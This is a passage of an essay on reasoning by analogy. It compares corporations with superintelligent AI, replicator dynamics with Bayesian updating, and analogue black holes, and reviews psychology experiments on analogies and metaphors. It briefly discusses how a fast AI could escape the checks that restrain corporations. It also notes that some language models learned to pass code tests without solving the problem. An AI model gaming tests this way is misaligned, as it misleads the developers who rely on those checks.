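People also make the reverse mistake of using an atypical member of a category to excuse a typical one, as in the argument that Martin Luther King was a criminal and a good man, so Al Capone may not have been so bad either. Car crashes are a marginal example of losing control of a machine, because steering and brakes work on almost every journey and a crash usually harms only a few people. They are therefore weak evidence about a system that nobody could steer or stop, though people discussing AI sometimes cite them to argue that losing control of a machine is nothing new.

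### Why odd cases make good tests

Atypical cases are still worth studying, because many features occur together in typical cases and we can't tell which of them produces the effect. For example, bats show that animals can fly without feathers, and ostriches show that having feathers isn't enough to fly. Someone who had seen only sparrows might think that animals need feathers to fly.

In Lakatos's dialogue, one pupil recommends studying the "lunatic fringe" of polyhedra, just as doctors learn about the healthy body from illness. Psychologists learned a great deal about memory from Henry Molaison after a surgeon removed part of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. The operation left him almost unable to form new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although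 he never remembered having tried it before.

In most people, learning a skill and remembering the lessons go together, so one kind of memory could have been responsible for both. If so, Molaison should not have improved. He is therefore a discriminating case, one about which two rival accounts predict different things. He was useful because he was so unusual, but that also meant he was no guide to how much other people remember.

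### Differences of degree and the choice of precedents

Two things can fall into one category because they lie on the same scale. The continuum fallacy is to conclude that there is no important difference between them just because there is no sharp boundary. We can tell a bald man from a man with a full head of hair, even though no particular number of hairs marks where baldness ends.

Differences of degree can also lead to completely different outcomes. If you throw a ball horizontally at 30 metres per second, it soon hits the ground. If there were no air or mountains in the way, a ball at 7,900 metres per second would never land, because the Earth's surface would curve away beneath it as fast as it fell. The two balls obey the same laws and differ only in speed. So even if a company and a future machine both have a place on some scale of intelligence, we still have to ask whether there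 is a threshold between them and what happens when something crosses it. (We can't assume that there is one just because the scale is long.)

People also disagree about which past cases to learn from. A reference class is a set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is. In reference class tennis, two people keep answering each other with new classes without giving a reason to prefer their own. One says that AI is a new technology, and that societies have adapted to new technologies before. The other says that AI is a more intelligent species, and that less intelligent species tend to do badly when a more intelligent one arrives. The first replies that AI is a commercial product. Each description has some merit, so they could continue indefinitely.

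To end the game, one of them has to explain why the same causes produce the outcome across their reference class, or show that forecasts based on that class have been accurate for similar things. The person who expects societies to adapt might say that earlier technologies spread slowly enough for people to notice the harms and pass laws. They could then check how fast AI is spreading and how quickly governments are responding.

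Some people reject every comparison. A critic complained in 2026 that arguments for catastrophic risk often depend on the premise that "AI is different". According to the critic, whenever someone mentions a precedent, defenders of the premise imagine a system intelligent enough to escape it. If experiments and factories take time, they say a clever enough system will find a way around the delay. Because nobody has specified the system in detail, they can imagine it differing from any precedent in whatever way suits their argument. Evidence from present systems can't count against the premise either, because the premise is about later ones. The critic concluded that no observation could change the mind of someone who reasons like this.

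The critic also argued that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. But the past can be a poor guide when we know of a relevant difference. A reader replied that electricity and the telephone never took over all mental work, but this doesn't show that AI never will. It is much clearer how AI could, because it can carry out mental tasks itself.

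Refusing all comparisons protects a claim without telling us anything, as Delta's redefinitions do. Naming a particular difference can be more like the teacher's repair, provided that the difference affects a step in the argument. For example, if someone points out that governments control large corporations, one could reply that governments manage this partly because corporations react slowly, whereas software need not. This is a better answer than "AI is different" because we can investigate whether it is true.

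### Corporations as slow AIs

The science fiction writer Charles Stross compared corporations with AI in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a 2017 talk at a hacker congress in Leipzig. He introduced himself as someone who tells lies for money, but he meant the comparison seriously. Boing Boing (2017) reported that Stross and fellow science fiction writer Ted Chiang regard corporations as "slow AIs". On this view, corporations show what happens when people build "machines" to pursue one kind of growth above all moral considerations. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, describes Stross's analogy between corporations, AI and the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that turns everything, including us, into paperclips because its only aim is to make as many as possible.

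There is a good deal to be said for the comparison. A corporation makes decisions, pursues goals and can outlive everyone who founded it. It can do things that none of its members could do alone. Its goal, usually profit, is not the same as human welfare, and shareholders can replace managers who forget this. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer, and they could do so without anybody in them wanting customers to die. We also have centuries of records about corporations and none about superintelligent machines. (The comparison is narrower than one with capitalism as a whole, which has no directors and no payroll.)

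The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster, a collective one combines many lesser minds, and a quality one thinks better than any human. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, corporations come closest to the collective kind. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom reserves the term for groups much more powerful than any that exist today, so corporations don't qualify even as collective superintelligences.

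Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from a website on mathematics and AI, considers the relevant properties one at a time to avoid the continuum fallacy. Corporations do best when people can divide up the work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because different people can work on the wings, engines and controls at the same time.

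Choosing a move in a game is much harder to divide. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010, when the best humans could still beat any program. The company probably wouldn't play much better than its strongest player, so it would lose to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world, in which tens of thousands of people voted on the moves over the internet.

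Kasparov's victory over the World refutes the claim that a large enough group will outplay any individual. It is much weaker evidence that groups add little, because Kasparov found the game unusually hard, and the World, helped by a few strong young players who recommended moves, played far better than its average voter could have alone.

A simple calculation suggests why numbers help less than we might hope. Suppose that everyone in a company proposes a plan, and that the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds are between 90 and 110. The best of 10 plans will then score about 115 on average, the best of 100 about 125 and the best of 1,000 about 132. Each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller gain. This also assumes that people think independently and that managers can recognise the best plan. When the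 program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators at first thought that one of its strongest moves was a mistake. A committee choosing among suggestions would probably have rejected it. (A corporation built AlphaGo, so a fair comparison has to leave out what corporations achieve by using AI.)

Corporations also can't think faster than the people in them. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, with 90 days of work that others could share and 10 days of steps that each depend on the one before. With 1,000 perfectly organised people, it would take 10 + 90/1,000, or 10.09 days, and with a million it would still take just over 10. A machine that thinks ten times as fast as a person could finish the dependent steps in one day if it didn't have to wait for anything in the outside world.

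Self-improvement is a less clear difference between corporations and AI. Arbital says that corporations show little interest in improving how they think. For example, very few have set up internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, and the prices show how likely they think it is. Arbital suggests that managers may find the answers embarrassing. This seems too harsh as a generalisation, since corporations do reorganise themselves, sometimes very successfully. When Ford introduced the moving assembly line, the time needed to assemble a chassis fell from over 12 hours to about an hour and a half. But Ford couldn't redesign its workers' or managers' brains, and Arbital is right that this limits how far such improvements can go. An AI system that could rewrite its own program might not have the same limit.

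Corporations don't have much unity of purpose either. An executive may turn down a profitable but illegal scheme because he fears prison. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to becoming paperclips. Yudkowsky's theorem about agents with circular preferences applies only to those that consistently avoid the tea drinker's losses. Neither corporations nor their employees do, so the theorem gives no reason to think a corporation maximises any one thing. Arbital adds that people can often see a better strategy than the one their company is following. By contrast, many copies of one program might cooperate perfectly, although being copies doesn't guarantee it.

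Finally, corporations face rivals, governments and trading partners of similar or greater power, whose members think at the same speed. If a company had a competitor's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would take most of the risk and receive only part of the benefit. According to Arbital, a machine might escape such pressures by getting far ahead. If the second-best project were two months behind and the leading machine thought 1,000 times as fast as people, the machine would have about 167 years' worth of thinking time before its rival caught up. How much it could do in that time would again depend on how often it had to wait for experiments, factories or people.

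Some of these differences are better established than others. We can already observe that software is easy to copy and can do some tasks far faster than we can. Whether a machine could keep improving itself, or would pursue a single goal, is much less certain. A paperclip maximizer would try to turn people into paperclips only because philosophers defined it that way. Arbital's list therefore shows that corporations are not paperclip maximizers, but not that developers will build one.

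### Which conclusions survive

Corporations are good counterexamples to some universal claims. Tobacco companies did serious harm without anyone wanting the harm, which refutes the claim that an organisation or machine can do serious harm only if somebody wants it. Standard Oil had superhuman abilities and the US government still broke it up in 1911, so it is false that nothing with such abilities can ever be subject to human control. We can't infer from either example how often to expect such outcomes from AI.

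One claim of shared structure also still holds, which is that when people reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, behaviour tends to shift towards the stand-in. The American bank Wells Fargo set demanding sales targets, and its employees opened many accounts that customers had not asked for. Similarly, developers reward language models for code that passes certain tests, and some models have learned to pass the tests without solving the problem. We can investigate this relation separately in banks and in models, and it does not depend on their being alike in speed or unity.

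The analogy with corporations does not show that superintelligent machines would be no more dangerous than corporations. Corporations are less dangerous than they might be because they react slowly, employ people who can refuse to cooperate, and face rivals of similar strength. A fast machine without human members would lack at least the first two of these limits. The analogy therefore fails for such a machine by Bartha's standard, because the machine lacks features critical to the conclusion. The argument is stronger for an AI system that works at a human pace and needs human approval at each step, though its developers would have to keep those limits in place.

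Corporations may be a serious danger, but that doesn't show whether machines are dangerous too. Other people conclude that corporations are the real danger, and Arbital objects that this changes the subject unless one has already argued that superintelligent machines are harmless or very unlikely. Stross, as Boing Boing reports it, suggests that technology billionaires are projecting their fears about their own businesses onto computers. He may be right, but people can fear something dangerous for a bad reason, so we would still have to examine the machines.

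The laws that restrain corporations might not restrain AI systems. Fines and prison sentences work on a corporation largely because its managers and owners don't want to lose their money or their freedom, and we can't assume that an AI system would care about either. Such laws can still affect AI, because corporations build and run most of the leading systems. If a government makes developers liable for the harm their systems cause, their managers have a reason to be careful, even if the systems themselves are nothing like corporations.

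## When two processes follow the same equations

The strongest support for a claim that two processes share a structure is a proof that both follow the same equation. Nobody has written down such an equation for corporations and superintelligent machines, but people have for some other pairs of processes. The best-known case connects natural selection with Bayes' rule for learning from evidence, and others involve betting markets and learning algorithms.

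### Bacteria and urns

Imagine 1,000 bacteria, of which 500 belong to strain A, 300 to strain B and 200 to strain C. After a day in a weak antibiotic, 20% of A, 50% of B and 80% of C are still alive. That leaves 100, 150 and 160, or 410 in all. The strains' shares have gone from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.24, 0.37 and 0.39. Biologists describe such changes with the discrete replicator equation:

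new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

A strain's fitness is the average number of individuals that each of its members contributes to the next round, here 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three strains. The population mean is 0.41, so strain C, with a current share of 0.2, has a new share of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.41, or 0.39.

Now imagine three urns in which 20%, 50% and 80% of the balls are red. Someone picks an urn out of your sight, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and draws a red ball from it. To work out which urn she probably used, you need Bayes' rule:

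new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ overall probability of the evidence

The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. A red ball had an overall probability of 0.41, so the three urns now have probabilities of about 0.24, 0.37 and 0.39.

The two rules match term by term. Harper noticed this in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi noticed it independently in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). Fitness can be greater than 1 and a likelihood can't, but dividing every fitness by the same large enough number brings them all below 1 without changing the shares.

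The match lets us use a theorem about one subject to answer a question about the other. The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed in effect that if each type's fitness stays constant, selection raises mean fitness by the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness. For the bacteria this is 0.055 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.13, so mean fitness rises from 0.41 to 0.54. If the person with the urns puts the ball back and draws again from the same urn, the probability of red also rises from 0.41 to 0.54. Harper concludes that Fisher's theorem is a mathematical fact that happens to model evolution, not a fact about natural selection itself.

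### Traders who bet by the Kelly rule

In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so we can read a ticket's price as a probability. In 1956 John Kelly worked out what fraction of your wealth to stake on each bet to make it grow as fast as possible over many bets. Suppose you think the event has probability p and the ticket costs m dollars. If p is higher than m, Kelly's rule is to stake the fraction (p − m) ÷ (1 − m) on the event. If p is lower, the rule is to stake (m − p) ÷ m against it.

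Suppose Ann has $50, Bob $30 and Cal $20, and they give an event probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that Kelly bettors' bets balance when the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, which here is 0.41. Ann stakes $25.61 against the event, while Bob stakes $4.58 on it and Cal $13.22. If it happens, Ann has $24.39, Bob $36.59 and Cal $39.02, the same shares as in the earlier example. Each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's price.

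None of the three traders has learned anything, but if each keeps the same belief for the next event, its price will be 0.54. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders, who started with equal money and random, fixed beliefs. The traders bet 150 times on an event with a probability of one half, and the price closely followed how often the event had happened so far.

The market also can't predict much worse than its best trader. A trader's share of the money grows whenever she gives the actual outcome a higher probability than the market price does, but her share can never exceed 100%. If she starts with 1% of the money, the product of the probabilities she gave to the actual outcomes can be at most 100 times the market's. Over 1,000 bets, that is an average advantage of less than half a percent per bet.

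The proof assumes that nobody takes a commission and that all the traders follow the Kelly rule, ignore their own effect on the price and don't treat the price as evidence of what others know. It covers only bets that somebody eventually settles, which are a small part of what people do in markets.

### Genes as players in a game

In multiplicative weights, a learning algorithm used in computer science, a program gives each of its options a weight, which is the probability that the program chooses it. After each round, the program multiplies every weight by 1 + ε × the option's payoff, where ε is a small number, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If we call 1 + ε × payoff the option's fitness, this is the replicator equation again. *Making the most of potential* adds that when ε is very large, the 1 stops mattering and the payoff itself takes the place of fitness.

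*Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) applied the algorithm to sexual reproduction. In the model, each gene is a player, its variants are the options, and a variant's weight is its frequency in the population. All players receive the same payoff because the genes in one body share its success or failure.

For example, let one gene have variants A and a, and another have B and b. Individuals with AB have a fitness of 1.03, those with ab 1.02, and those with Ab or aB 0.97. If 40% of the population carry A and, independently, 40% carry B, the average fitness of A is 0.4 × 1.03 + 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.994, while that of a is 1.000. A therefore becomes rarer, and so does B for the same reason. Eventually ab takes over, although AB is the fittest combination. Without sex, AB individuals would pass on their combination intact,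 and AB would take over even though only 16% of the population had it at the start. Chastain and colleagues conclude that selection under sex favours variants that do well with many partners.

Their proof requires all fitness values to be close. It also assumes an infinite population that mates at random and whose members carry one copy of each gene, with independent inheritance of different genes, generations that don't overlap and no mutation. In *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, Meir and Parkes (2015) later showed that variant frequencies match the algorithm even when fitness values differ widely.

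The four cases line up as follows:

| | Selection | Bayes' rule | Kelly traders | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has shares | Types in a population | Hypotheses | Traders | Options |
| What multiplies each share | Fitness | Likelihood | Probability the trader gave to what happened | 1 + ε × payoff |
| What we divide by | Mean fitness | Overall probability of the evidence | Price of what happened | Average multiplier |

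### What carries over

Anything we can derive from the equation alone holds in all four columns. For instance, a share of zero stays at zero. An extinct strain can't grow, no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis from zero, and a bankrupt trader can't bet. The limit on how far the best trader can beat the market also applies to hypotheses. If you start with 100 equally probable hypotheses and average their forecasts, weighted by Bayes' rule, the best hypothesis will have given the observed outcomes at most 100 times the probability you gave them.

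A guarantee proved for one process carries over to the other only in the form that was proved. The usual guarantee for multiplicative weights is that, over time, the program does nearly as well on average as if it had always chosen the best single option. This can be true even if the weights never settle. Chastain and colleagues claimed an easy proof that gene frequencies settle down, but *Game changing mutation* objects that they showed neither this nor that fitness constantly increases.

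Time in the equation is measured in rounds, which might last twenty minutes for bacteria or a millionth of a second for a program, so we can't infer from it how fast anything happens. We also can't infer what the things are made of, whether they have goals or whether anybody is worse off. In the examples, 590 bacteria died, Ann lost $25.61 and nothing happened to the urns. Winning also means something different in each case, since a high likelihood is a reason to believe a hypothesis, while antibiotic resistance helps a strain survive and has nothing to do with truth.

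Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, argues that natural selection is Bayesian inference because it follows the equation for a Bayesian update, and he defines Bayesian inference as any process that involves such an update. But money in three savings accounts with different interest rates also follows the equation, since each account's share of the total is multiplied by its own growth factor divided by the average growth factor. By Campbell's definition, the savings accounts are making inferences. He can define the word that way, but then calling selection an inference adds nothing to the observation that it follows the equation.

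Chastain and colleagues similarly wrote that evolution "*is* multiplicative updates". The version they published two years later, *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), refers more carefully to "the mathematical description of evolution". Shalizi was careful from the start, claiming only that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation.

### Where the match breaks

Suppose that 1% of strain C's offspring belong to a new strain, D. After the first round D has a share of about 0.004, up from zero, and no likelihood can do that to a hypothesis. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, therefore holds that the comparison with Bayes' rule works only for selection without mutation, in infinite populations. (In a small population, luck also matters. If C has a single member, it has a 20% chance of dying out on the first day, although it is the fittest strain.)

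Mutation can also lower mean fitness. If every bacterium has a fitness of 0.8 and a tenth of their offspring mutate to 0.2, the mean falls to 0.74. Fisher's term is zero here because the parents did not vary in fitness. Iacovacci adds a second term for the average effect of mutations, and treats each mutation as a natural experiment in which the parent is the control. His results are for organisms that reproduce asexually in an unchanging environment.

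The match with inference can be repaired by including mutation. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) compares the combination of selection and mutation to tracking something hidden that can change between observations. If somebody may secretly swap the urn after each draw, you would update on the ball's colour and then move some probability to the other urns to allow for a swap. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* also pairs this second step with mutation. The repaired mapping is more accurate, but it introduces a new difference, because the swap rate you assume can be wrong, whereas a mutation rate is not an assumption about anything.

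The match also fails when a type's fitness depends on the mix of types. A microbe's fitness often depends on its neighbours, whereas the chance of drawing red from an urn doesn't depend on how strongly you believe that urn is in use. Suppose that a share x of yeast cells make an enzyme that feeds all the cells around them. Every cell has a fitness of 1 + x, minus 0.2 for makers because making the enzyme uses energy. When 90% are makers, they have a fitness of 1.7 and non-makers have 1.9. The non-makers spread, the enzyme becomes scarcer, and mean fitness falls from 1.72 towards 1. Harper treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation because likelihoods can't depend on the mix of beliefs in this way. Theorems about Bayes' rule therefore need not hold for selection in general, and the theorem that the average improves does not.

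Markets have exceptions too. A trader who stakes everything on each bet will probably go bankrupt even if she is the best forecaster. If she always backs events with a true probability of 0.8, she has only an 11% chance of surviving ten bets. Many real bettors stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to staking the full Kelly amount using a probability between one's own estimate and the market price. When they simulated traders who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating, as if older results counted for less. They also warn that a Kelly bettor may accumulate the money even when less careful traders forecast better.

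### Does training a language model fit?

Developers train language models by gradient descent. For each of the model's adjustable numbers, the training program calculates the slope, which is how fast the error would rise if the number increased slightly. It then takes a small step downhill:

new number = old number − step size × slope

This is a different equation, whose numbers are not shares of anything, can be negative, and can move away from zero. Even where we can apply both methods to one problem, they give different results. Suppose we want to raise the mean fitness of the three strains by changing their shares. The slope for each share is that strain's fitness. With a step size of 0.1, and a correction so that the shares still add up to one, gradient ascent moves 0.03 from A to C and leaves B unchanged, because B's fitness is the plain average of the three. The replicator equation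 raises B from 0.3 to 0.37, because B's fitness is above the population's average of 0.41.

Harper mentions a closer connection between the replicator equation and gradient methods. Which way is steepest depends on how we measure the length of a step. If a change in share from 1% to 2% counts as a longer step than one from 50% to 51%, because it is easier to detect in data, then the continuous form of the replicator equation follows the steepest way up. Mathematicians call this direction the natural gradient. The replicator equation is therefore one kind of gradient method, but that doesn't make every gradient method a replicator equation. Developers normally use methods on large models that adjust their steps in other ways.

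Reinforcement learning is a closer fit. Developers often reward a model for high-scoring answers while penalising it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best compromise multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. *Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations* gives a general equation of this form that covers both Bayes' rule and decisions under limited resources. If the original model gives some answer 10% of the time and its factor is 7.4 times that of the other answers, the ideal model gives it 45% of the time. But this ideal is only the developers' target. They train the model towards it by gradient steps, and training may stop well short.

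Anyone who says that training a language model *is* natural selection therefore can't rely on the proofs about the replicator equation. They would need to identify a population in the training process, or make a looser comparison. (Whether culture has the inheritance and selection that Darwinian evolution requires is a separate question.)

### Can one system confirm claims about another?

Physicists have faced a harder version of this problem, because they can't examine one of the two systems they compare. In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation. Radiation from any known black hole would be far too weak to detect against the microwave glow that fills the sky. In 1981 William Unruh suggested studying fluids instead. If water drained from a bath faster than sound travels through it, nobody above could hear a loudspeaker below the plughole,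 just as no light escapes from a black hole. Under the right conditions, sound in such a "dumb hole" obeys the same equations as light near a black hole, so the dumb hole should emit similar radiation. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported finding this radiation in a gas so cold that its atoms behaved as a single quantum system.

Physicists disagreed about what Steinhauer had shown. In a passage from *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), he speaks of "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction", while Daniel Harlow thinks such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

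Hawking's equations may fail at very short wavelengths. If we trace the radiation back to the edge of the black hole, its wavelength shrinks below the scale at which physicists expect their current theories to break down. Similarly, the fluid's equations fail at wavelengths shorter than the distance between atoms.

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that the experiments could confirm Hawking's prediction, but not through the shared equations alone. We would also need what they call universality arguments, which are independent, evidence-backed reasons to think that the effect doesn't depend on the fine details of the system. Experimenters would also have to find the effect in several quite different media. The paper didn't claim that anyone had yet met these conditions.

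Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this begs the question. We can learn about black holes from the fluid only if Hawking's equations describe black holes adequately, which is what we wanted to find out.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, reject both positions. The best-known universality argument starts from conditions that black holes may not meet, so finding the effect in more fluids adds little. But they think Crowther and colleagues' objection would also rule out Galileo's inference that the Moon has mountains, which assumed that light travels in straight lines there. They prefer to go back to Hesse and look for physical similarities that we can recognise without assuming Hawking's equations. If the radiation survives when the fluid's equations break down, the breakdown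 of Hawking's equations at short wavelengths may threaten his prediction less than it seemed to.

This third view seems the most reasonable, though it may not yield much support. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that some general fact settles the question the same way for fluids and black holes, and an 80% chance that the two are unrelated. If we start out 50% confident that black holes radiate, finding the effect in a fluid should raise our confidence to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If we already expect all fluids to behave alike, finding it in ten more fluids will leave our confidence at 60%, because those results don't show that black holes behave like fluids. In a more general Bayesian analysis, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues also found that the support from additional systems levels off. The 20% has to come from what we know about fluids and black holes, since the equations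 match equally well whatever percentage we choose.

People who compare AI with markets or evolution can check whether an equation fits a present system by recording what happens during training. They can't do this for a machine that nobody has built, so a study of betting markets is evidence about such a machine only to the extent that we have some other reason to expect the same equation to describe it.

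## How people judge analogies in practice

Most people who compare AI with markets or evolution have no equation to check, so they rely on their own sense of whether the comparison fits and whether it explains anything. Psychologists have tested how reliable that sense is, mostly using small problems with known answers.

### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. Some of the students had first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under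 a small group, so the general splits up his army and sends the groups down different roads to arrive together.

In one experiment, the researchers told the students that the story might contain hints. Of the 47 who read it, 76% proposed all or part of the solution with converging rays, compared with 8% of the 50 who read no story. Another 45 read about a general who splits up his army in the same way, but to stage a parade the whole country can see, and 49% of them proposed converging rays. The two stories describe the general's solution in almost the same words, so the difference probably came from how well his problem matched the doctor's.

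Students did much worse when nobody told them to use the story. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what they thought was a memory test. Twelve of them were then told that one of the stories might help with the puzzle, and 11 of those solved it. Only three of the 15 who got no hint did. Two of those three gave only part of the solution and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so the difficulty was noticing that it was relevant.

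These groups were small, but the pattern has held up. Pedone (2001) sums up Gick and Holyoak's experiments as showing that about 10% of people find the solution with no story, about 30% with a story, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that people with a hint did significantly better.

Someone who reads that AI is like capitalism doesn't have to notice the analogy unaided, but it may crowd out other ideas. In the first experiment, students who read the fortress story offered an average of 1.17 solutions besides the converging rays, while students given no story averaged 2.12. Only 2% of the fortress group suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those given no story. Having fewer ideas does little harm if the analogy leads to the right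 answer, but the students couldn't be sure it would.

Gick and Holyoak also saw people carry over a solution that fails. They asked 45 students to think of their own ways to capture the fortress before they tackled the tumour. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another, ten went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time. Only three of the other 21 did so. As the puzzle is worded, this doesn't work, because the rays affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally however the doctor spaces them. (The researchers had asked for every idea, including rejected ones, so some of the ten may have seen the flaw.)

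One student found such a flaw by comparing the two situations part by part. In the student's version of the story, the army tunnels under the mines. The student pointed out that an army can do this because mines lie near the surface, whereas healthy tissue surrounds a tumour on every side. Writing down the mapping encourages everyone to check analogies this way. It also turns up differences that don't matter. For example, the mines would destroy the army, while the rays would destroy the tissue. But splitting up the force prevents the damage in both cases, so the solution still carries over.

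### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for the plots of films or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

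Part of the fall may be statistical, because people who rate themselves unusually high partly by chance tend to give a lower rating the next time, whatever they do in between. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, this also explains part of the Dunning-Kruger effect, a related finding that most non-experts overestimate their abilities, though researchers disagree about how much. But chance doesn't obviously explain why people are more overconfident about zips than about films.

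People may also mistake knowing what something does, or how to use it, for knowing how it works. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio waves carry the signal. Someone who can explain how to connect the phone may feel able to explain the radio waves too. Similarly, people who know that prices rise when goods are scarce, and that chatbots answer questions, may feel that they understand how markets and chatbots both "process information", which they could test by trying to write down the steps.

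Irrelevant additions can also make an explanation seem better than it is. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the attentional blink, in which people who have just spotted one item in a rapid series often miss another that follows closely. Half of the good explanations and half of the bad ones contained irrelevant neuroscience. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes the good explanations as giving a mechanism and the bad ones as only restating the finding.

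Weisberg's participants found bad explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience. For example, a bad explanation of the attentional blink might be that people have trouble detecting something so soon after detecting something else. Adding that the frontal lobes are active at the time doesn't improve the explanation, since nobody doubted that the brain was involved. According to the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, the additions made no difference to how satisfying participants found the good explanations. The first study had 81 participants with no training in neuroscience, but students in an introductory neuroscience class responded the same way. In later work, Weisberg and other colleagues found that the effect did not depend on the length of the explanation or on jargon.

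A related claim, that pictures of brains make people more inclined to believe a scientific argument, has much weaker support. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to reproduce the effect. We therefore shouldn't assume that every scientific-looking addition makes an argument more persuasive.

*People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that people like in explanations, whether or not those features make the explanations more accurate. People prefer explanations that are longer, cite more causes, or give the phenomenon a name, even if the name explains nothing. They also like explanations that cite a purpose, even for natural phenomena that have none. Land's thesis that capitalism and AI tend towards the same end offers a name and something close to a purpose. Its appeal is therefore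 weak evidence that it is true, though nobody in these experiments judged the thesis itself.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether a metaphor can change which policies people favour. They gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of the answers from the beast group emphasised enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% from the virus group. The rest emphasised reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students identified the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most pointed to the crime figures.

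In a second experiment, with 253 people, the two reports differed only in one word, "beast" or "virus", and the shares were 71% and 54%. The word had no effect in a third experiment, in which people gave a synonym for it before reading a report without the metaphor. In the last two experiments, people chose which aspect of the problem to investigate, and the metaphor affected their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. The researchers concluded that people use a metaphor to interpret what they read next. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they reported an effect even when people chose from a list of policies.

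In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a neutral version, which the earlier experiments lacked, that simply called crime a "problem". They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, and none showed an effect of the metaphor. In the first two, people ranked the policies both before and after reading, and they moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the American average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Without the first ranking, some of that change could easily have been attributed to the beast metaphor.

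Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that people had come to understand one policy on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale where 100 is pure enforcement, people had earlier rated it 59 on average, but in 2014 they rated it 37. The researchers reclassified it as reform, then combined the largest of Steen's experiments with a new one of their own. With the new classification, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group preferred enforcement. With the old one, the virus metaphor appeared to make people *more* inclined to enforcement. The ratings gave the researchers a reason for the change, but the result is not strong evidence because its direction depends on how one policy is classified.

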